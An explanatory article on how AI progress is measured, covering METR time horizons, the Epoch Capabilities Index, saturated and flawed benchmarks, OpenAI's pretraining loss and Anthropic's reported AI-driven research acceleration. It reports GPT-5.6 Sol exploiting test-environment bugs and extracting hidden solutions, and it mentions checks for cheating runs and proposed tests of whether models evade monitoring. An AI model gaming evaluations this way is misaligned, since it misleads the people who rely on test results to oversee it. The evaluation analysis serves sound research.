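A score of 60% on a benchmark means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed expressing a model's ability in human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

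1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks that a computer can mark. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers then check for runs in which it cheated.
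3. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from near one to near zero:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success drops each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

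Under the formula, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 33% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its chance is 80% on tasks of about half an hour, so its 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon can have better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

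METR (2026) published a table in January with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. In that table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied the corrected figures from METR's data file in October. The table below uses the corrected figures for the three models that have intervals and the January figures for the older models. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam.

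| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 min (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 min (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 min (27 to 170) |
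| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of times the horizon doubled. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4 with a horizon 61 times as long, which is just under six doublings, or one every 148 days. METR fits a line through all the leading models instead of picking two, but the result still depends on where the line starts. In the January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days if the fit began in 2024, every 131 days if it began in 2023, and roughly every 200 days over the whole series since 2019. These rates are equivalent to yearly growth of 17-fold, sevenfold and three-and-a-half-fold.

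The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on its original suite, and its larger suite raised the estimate for the same model by more than half. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon changed less, but its 80% horizon rose to 49 minutes from the 27 minutes reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR points out that most of the 14 models it re-estimated stayed within their old confidence intervals, but this is mostly because the intervals are wide.

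Claude Opus 4.6 is the best example of how hard these horizons can be to measure. Its 50% horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. But its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer. Opus 4.6 had improved on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on medium ones. This flattened the curve of its success rate against task length, making the point where the curve crosses 50% hard to locate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR as saying that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

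Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because a contractor who has never seen the code works more slowly than someone who wrote it. If every time were double the correct value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would distort the growth rate. For instance, METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out the people who gave up, and presumably more people give up on long tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR recruited a very small group of testers, many of them from its own circle.

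### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can cover the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6, because a test that GPT-4 could partly solve is far too easy for its successors. Epoch AI's index therefore links benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them. If an old model and an intermediate model were tested on benchmark A, and the intermediate model and a new one on benchmark B, the old and new models can be compared through the intermediate one. Epoch AI says the index began with nearly 40 benchmarks.

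The calculation borrows from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who answered different questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch starts with only a large, incomplete table of scores, and a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. A model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it. The curve is the same as METR's, except that Epoch infers difficulty from the models' results, whereas METR bases it on how long the task takes people.

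If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 50%, and one at 150 73%. Models at 170 and 180 should score 95% and 98%. A ten-point gain in ability raises the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only three near the top, so a nearly saturated benchmark adds little to the index.

Adding 100 to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the equation does not determine the scale. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. An ECI of 150 therefore has no meaning alone, and a model at 150 cannot be called "15% better" than one at 130. Differences between scores do have meaning, and Epoch AI considers a rise from 100 to 110 as impressive, in theory, as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the assumed shape of the curve, but customers may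 well care more about one gain than the other.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by Epoch |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
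| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The values come from several editions of the index. Epoch AI refits its statistical model whenever new scores arrive, so an old AI model's rating can change by a few tenths of a point without being retested. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate, based on data to December 2025, was about 15 points a year.

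Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that GPT-4 led the index for a record time. A new model then took first place 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. That is close to the six-week half-life that Vercel found among software developers, so developers may have good reasons for switching models.

Some of those changes in the lead may not have been real. The lead changed 17 times in 28 months, or about once every 50 days. The best score rises by 14 or 15 points a year, so it gains only about two points in that time, while the interval around a single model's score is typically three to five points wide. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 in March 2025 and lost it to o3 in April, and its interval overlaps with both of theirs. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal, but a ranking that depends on two points could easily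 change when Epoch adds another benchmark. The rise of about 30 points from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra is far too large to be explained by this kind of error.

Epoch acknowledges other weaknesses in the index. Some scores come from the developers, who can choose which results to publish, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than the index suggests. A single number also hides specialization, since a model with a general ECI of 155 could perform like a 160 in mathematics.

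### When progress sped up

Both measures show a speed-up in 2024, but by different amounts. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024, from about eight points a year to about 15. It found a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons in October 2024. The six-month difference is probably unimportant, since a few models more or fewer can move the date of the break. The gap between 40% and 90% is harder to dismiss. METR's own figures suggest a bigger change than Epoch found in them, because the doubling time was 89 days in recent years, less than half the 200 days for a longer period, although the longer period includes those recent years.

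The two scales convert roughly into each other. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the METR horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. METR's fit from 2023 onward gives 131 days. Both numbers are uncertain enough that so close a match is probably partly chance, but it suggests that the 89-day figure is a high estimate of the underlying pace.

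Reasoning models seem to account for most of the speed-up. Epoch's 14 points a year compares with six for non-reasoning models, which improved no faster than the whole frontier did before 2024. Laboratories train reasoning models largely on problems that a computer can check, and METR's tasks and most of the ECI's benchmarks are of the same kind. Both measures would therefore show a speed-up in 2024 even if models had improved no faster than before at everything else, so their agreement is not really independent confirmation.

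It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 and came out 392 days later, a rate of about 16 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at a similar rate, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both rates are slightly above Epoch's 14 points a year, but the choice of dates could easily account for the difference.

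Anthropic's internal figures rose faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The finding is compatible with a steady ECI, because a company that is behind its rivals can speed up a great deal before it moves the frontier, and Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up for part of that period.

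### Tests that the best models have outgrown

Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in the later suite take 16 hours or more. METR therefore gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours in May 2026 and noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

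Five tasks are too few to locate the 50% point. Suppose a model has a curve as flat as that of Claude Opus 4.6 (β of about 0.4), and METR has only the five 16-hour tasks. The formula gives a horizon of about eight hours if the model succeeds on two of them and 32 hours if it succeeds on three. One more success therefore adds two doublings, or about six months of progress at the fastest of METR's rates. The real fit also uses the shorter tasks, which steadies the estimate, but they help little when a model solves nearly all of them.

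In June, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions more often than any public model METR had tested. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The low figure presumably counts runs with cheating as failures. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at a doubling time of 89 days. METR considered none of the values reliable and thought Sol was probably not far above the state of the art.

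The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought the talk of models "breaking" METR's chart was misleading. He argued that the existing tasks could still measure plenty of further progress if the required success rate were 80% or 95% instead of 50% (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He was right about the 80% level. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, two doublings short of 16 hours, so METR could have kept using that measure for perhaps another six to nine months.

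To measure time horizons at much higher reliability, METR would need many very short tasks. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 held at higher reliability levels, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. If even one task in a hundred were faulty, 99% would be out of reach however capable the model was.

METR replaced its original suite with a new evaluation, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities have continued to grow exponentially. The lengths of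 the new tasks are partly estimated, because hiring enough skilled people to spend weeks on each one would be expensive and some would give up. The new suite therefore covers longer tasks but relies less on the direct timing that made the original horizon easy to interpret.

Tests written by mathematicians have also become saturated. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, meant to resemble research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

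Those two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch published a corrected edition in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems. The rise is still large after allowing for the errors. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and all the early model's correct answers were on sound ones, it solved about 9% of the sound problems, and the score rose from there to nearly 98% in 14 months.

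Steady progress in mathematics could have produced this jump in scores. The best models had an ECI a little below 150 when Tier 4 appeared, and GPT-6 Astra had 167. For Epoch's equation to give about 5% at the first level and 97.6% at the second, the benchmark needs a slope of roughly 0.35. At that slope, a model goes from 10% to 90% by gaining about 13 ECI points, and the best models usually improve by that much in under a year. Scores therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, even when progress is steady. This is a rough calculation, and models may have improved faster in mathematics than in general, but it is a good reason not to infer acceleration from a single score. The same caution applies to the abrupt rises on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles.

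A benchmark can also stop measuring progress at scores well below 100% if its answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the main test of coding ability, has 500 tasks in which a model repairs real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every task correctly without seeing the tests might have scored only in the eighties.

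OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so the highest scores are nearly impossible to interpret. A model that scores 90% could program very well, or it could remember what the faulty tests require. OpenAI said the benchmark no longer had value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, also found faulty tasks.

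People tend to notice errors of this kind late. While models solve only a third of a benchmark, the tasks that they all fail get little attention, because some tasks should be too hard. Once models solve most of the benchmark, its errors cause a disproportionate share of the remaining failures. The errors therefore most affect comparisons between the best models, which are the ones laboratories advertise.

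### Well-specified tasks and real work

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a full day's work. Its contractors resemble new hires, so a task that takes them eight hours may take an experienced employee much less time. The test tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a computer can't score.

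The trend seems to extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, though the data were often less robust. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in some other office job, with both doubling every few months.

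Witkin's most serious objection is about messy tasks. METR's original paper scored its longer tasks for "messiness" by counting features that make real work difficult, such as mistakes that are hard to undo. Witkin points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and he thinks this should have been the headline result. The models in that paper date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is badly out of date. His point about the headline still holds, and METR's own evidence supports it. Agents scored substantially lower when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

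The November update tries to measure this directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The sample is small, and METR's staff are demanding judges of the kind of work they do themselves. But reinforcement learning also has the most trouble with these tasks, because no program can immediately check whether a research idea is good.

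Figures from inside the companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can reliably do. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October. Months earlier, METR had credited Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a similar success rate. Naam calculates that benchmark trends overstate the tasks agents can reliably do at OpenAI and Google by more than thirtyfold, though he extrapolates the benchmark figure from the ECI. Part of the gap arises because the estimates use different people's hours, and a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take one of METR's contractors several days.

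## Figures the laboratories publish about their own progress

Outsiders can test a model only once its maker gives them access, and they see little of the work that goes into the next one. The laboratories have records of their unreleased models and of this work. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some figures that companies normally keep private, partly because both were calling for limits on how fast the industry moves. These figures reflect the research more directly than any outside test, but each company chose which ones to release, and hardly anyone else can check them.

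### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

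Perplexity is the loss converted into a number of choices:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 gives a perplexity of e^0.91, or 2.48, so GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 1/2.48, or 40%. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, gave it 37%. The best model for which Pachocki gives a figure, with a loss of about 0.76, gave it 47%. These conversions assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. If OpenAI used base 2, GPT-4's perplexity would be 1.88, but the loss would have fallen just as steeply.

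Pachocki thinks an improvement as small as 40% to 47% matters because new abilities have appeared as the loss fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and when it switched to a model with a loss of 0.76, the model began to solve them one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss, so the measure is of little use for predicting what a model will do.

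OpenAI acknowledges other weaknesses in its essay. Laboratories test on different texts and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Predicting the next token is not a task anyone needs done. The loss also has a floor above zero, because no model could predict every token with certainty, and nobody knows how high that floor is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, and 58% if it is 0.65.

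The most serious weakness is that loss does not reflect gains from reasoning at all. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), made this the main point of his reply for the company, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and published Anthropic's own loss curve with it. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

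| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | – |

The index rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. Reinforcement learning accounted for nearly all of the gain. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

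Kaplan's objection matters for policy because Pachocki wants laboratories to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. A company under such a limit could do more reinforcement learning instead. IT之家 reports that Kaplan would rather combine measures, including benchmarks run on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

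### The break in February 2026

Two days after the essay, METR published an analysis of the 13 models on OpenAI's plot. METR found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

The old rate is an average over two very different periods. By OpenAI's account, GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. That is roughly 0.16 a year, the same rate as in 2026. The decline then stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Two models are weak evidence for a rate, but they suggest that pretraining at OpenAI may have returned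 to an earlier pace in 2026 after a long pause.

GPT-4.5 fits this reading. It was larger than models released around the same time, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so OpenAI could reach that loss 14 months earlier when it was willing to pay for a big model. Between the two releases, OpenAI made most of its progress through reinforcement learning on smaller models.

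One possible explanation for the break is that AI has begun to speed up the research. In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The dates support a smaller role for automation. Most of the design work for a model released in February 2026 must have taken place in 2025, when the best public models completed tasks of a few hours about half the time. OpenAI also has an obvious reason to exaggerate AI's part because it sells AI, which makes Pachocki's modest estimate more credible.

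A post on the forum LessWrong similarly argued that a backlog of human research and computing capacity had arrived all at once. New data centres take years to build, and an improvement to pretraining does not appear in the record until the company trains a large new model that uses it. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in roughly four years, or just under 0.04 a year. Researchers could have been finding improvements at that steady rate throughout, and the plot would still show a plateau and then a steep drop if OpenAI left most of them unused until 2026.

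Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, has raised another possibility, that the break is an artefact of how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data and that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A new tokenizer can hide progress. If it cuts the same code into 5% fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 / 0.95, or 0.958. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement of 0.054, although the plot shows almost none. Left uncorrected, such a change would make the curve before 2026 look too flat and the break too sharp. It could not produce the steep fall afterwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

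Measuring loss on OpenAI's own code could affect the later part of the curve. Newer models may have trained on programs that resemble the snapshot, or the snapshot may include code that earlier OpenAI models wrote, which would be easy for newer ones to predict. In either case, the loss would fall faster on this code than on other text.

OpenAI could show fairly easily whether the fall in loss is an artefact by publishing the loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, on several kinds of text and with error margins. Separating AI's contribution from the backlog is harder. It would require the training compute of each model, to show how much of the fall came from bigger runs, and the dates on which OpenAI's researchers first tested each improvement. If the backlog explains the fall, the curve should flatten in 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas help from AI should keep it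 steep.

So far, the benchmark scores have not had a break like the one in the loss. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the best ECI score was rising barely faster than before, even though pretraining had sped up sevenfold. Perhaps reinforcement learning was yielding less by then, and better pretraining made up for it. Or the gains may be mostly in areas the index hardly covers, such as open problems in mathematics. Whatever the reason, the sevenfold figure does not measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving overall.

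### Models that only the laboratories have

OpenAI's plot ends with a model that the company had not released. Mowshowitz sees a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2, which was five days old when the essay appeared. At the 2026 rate, each 0.01 difference in loss between two models corresponds to about 23 days of pretraining progress. That conversion leaves out reinforcement learning, which the unreleased model may not have finished.

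METR learned more about Anthropic's unreleased models from the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from METR's report by their code names. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after the report, so customers may have received one of the three models then.

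Laboratories have kept finished models back for months since at least 2022. METR also found an unreleased Anthropic model from that year, and OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months after training it. The best ECI score was then rising by about eight points a year, so seven months put OpenAI's researchers roughly 4.7 points ahead of the public. A four-month delay at the more recent rate of 14 points a year gives the same lead. By this rough comparison, the delay has become shorter, but the private lead in ability has not shrunk. The lead would be larger at a company improving faster than the frontier as a whole, as Anthropic seems to have been.

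Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress, from 1.7 times in the company's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 times in METR's estimate. A straight line that Anthropic had fitted to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend, but the next public model, Opus 4.7, was only one point above it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos with no lasting change of rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

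### How much of the work AI does

A laboratory can use its best model to help build the next one long before customers see either. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Claude probably wrote closer to 90% of it than 80%. At exactly 80%, people would still have been writing 1.6 times as much code as before, which seems unlikely when they had Claude to do it for them.

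Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. Researchers also choose questions, read results and wait for experiments, so their output cannot have grown eightfold. A common way for economists to treat such cases is to multiply the inputs, each with a weight:

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

If code has a weight of one half and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. With a weight of one third, it yields twice as much. Kwa tried several standard models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could produce. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If Claude uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the two estimates drop to 2 and 1.6.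 Kwa warns that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but nobody else did.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing. Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising the work it led.

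Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect assessing its own contribution. A newer model might also give higher ratings than an older one for the same work, or be better at recognising what earlier models contributed. Anthropic could test for these effects by having outside researchers rate a sample of the same projects. The figure is also a share, which can rise without any increase in speed, for example if Claude takes on many small projects that nobody would otherwise have done.

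Anthropic's staff gave a more modest account in interviews with METR. They said research advances mainly with AI's help and only slightly through work AI does alone, Infobae reports, though METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

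The staff's estimates of their own productivity are much higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Researchers who write experiments faster still have to share the same processors to run them.

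METR had criticised an earlier survey by Anthropic on similar grounds. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. People are also bad at judging how much AI tools speed up their work. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at estimating how long the work would have taken without them.

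### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR based its main estimate on benchmark scores, which avoid the problem of self-assessment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. The figure of 1.9 comes from the AECI alone, while METR's overall estimate, which also allows for uncertainty beyond statistical error, is about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

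According to Infobae, METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline for its overall judgement and acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, an ordinary year would look fast by comparison. The index may also exaggerate the gain because its tasks are easy to check.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with wide uncertainty. This estimate matters to a dispute about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the company expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic itself had found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

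METR's central estimate is a speed-up of 1.9 times, an increase of 0.9 times the old pace. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, short of a doubling. At 2.8, the top of the statistical interval, the same calculation gives 2.4. The central estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's view, but the data could not rule out Cotra's reading.

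It is also unclear how METR could know that AI was responsible. METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster, which removes one obvious alternative explanation. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI supports this. According to IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less. That threshold is about 300 times GPT-3's training compute, and the largest training runs grew several-fold a year over the six years in between.

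Laboratories buy more than training compute. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. More staff and more processors for small experiments would speed up research without adding to the training compute of any released model. Pachocki credited long-term research and computing with most of OpenAI's gain. The two companies may have sped up for different reasons, but it is at least as likely that nobody can yet reliably tell how much each cause contributed.

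The public cannot settle this from METR's report because of Anthropic's cuts. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the argument. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He concluded that AI is speeding up the research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

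### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at tasks that come up in the companies' own research, but Anthropic has not. In September, OpenAI published monthly results for January to July 2026, and in November it published a longer series using a revised method. Google gave results for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Ramez Naam considers these records a much better guide than benchmarks to what AI can do in practice, and he calls Anthropic irresponsible for not publishing similar data.

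At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, which Naam had adjusted upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools. Using the rough conversion from ECI points to time horizons, he estimated that the benchmarks would imply about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times those figures. By his figures, the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, overestimates the length of real tasks agents can complete by more than a hundredfold.

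METR times its tasks with contractors who are new to the code, which may account for up to a factor of ten in the ratio of 33 or 41. Dividing by ten leaves the benchmark estimates three to four times too high, or about two doublings. With one doubling every 130 days, real tasks would lag the benchmarks by seven to nine months, or by nearly two years without the correction. Both lags are far shorter than the original ratios suggest, and Naam points out that exponential growth soon closes gaps of this size.

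Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This claim matters more than his claim about the gap between benchmarks and research work, because if the slower growth continued, that gap would keep widening and most forecasts based on METR's chart would be much too fast.

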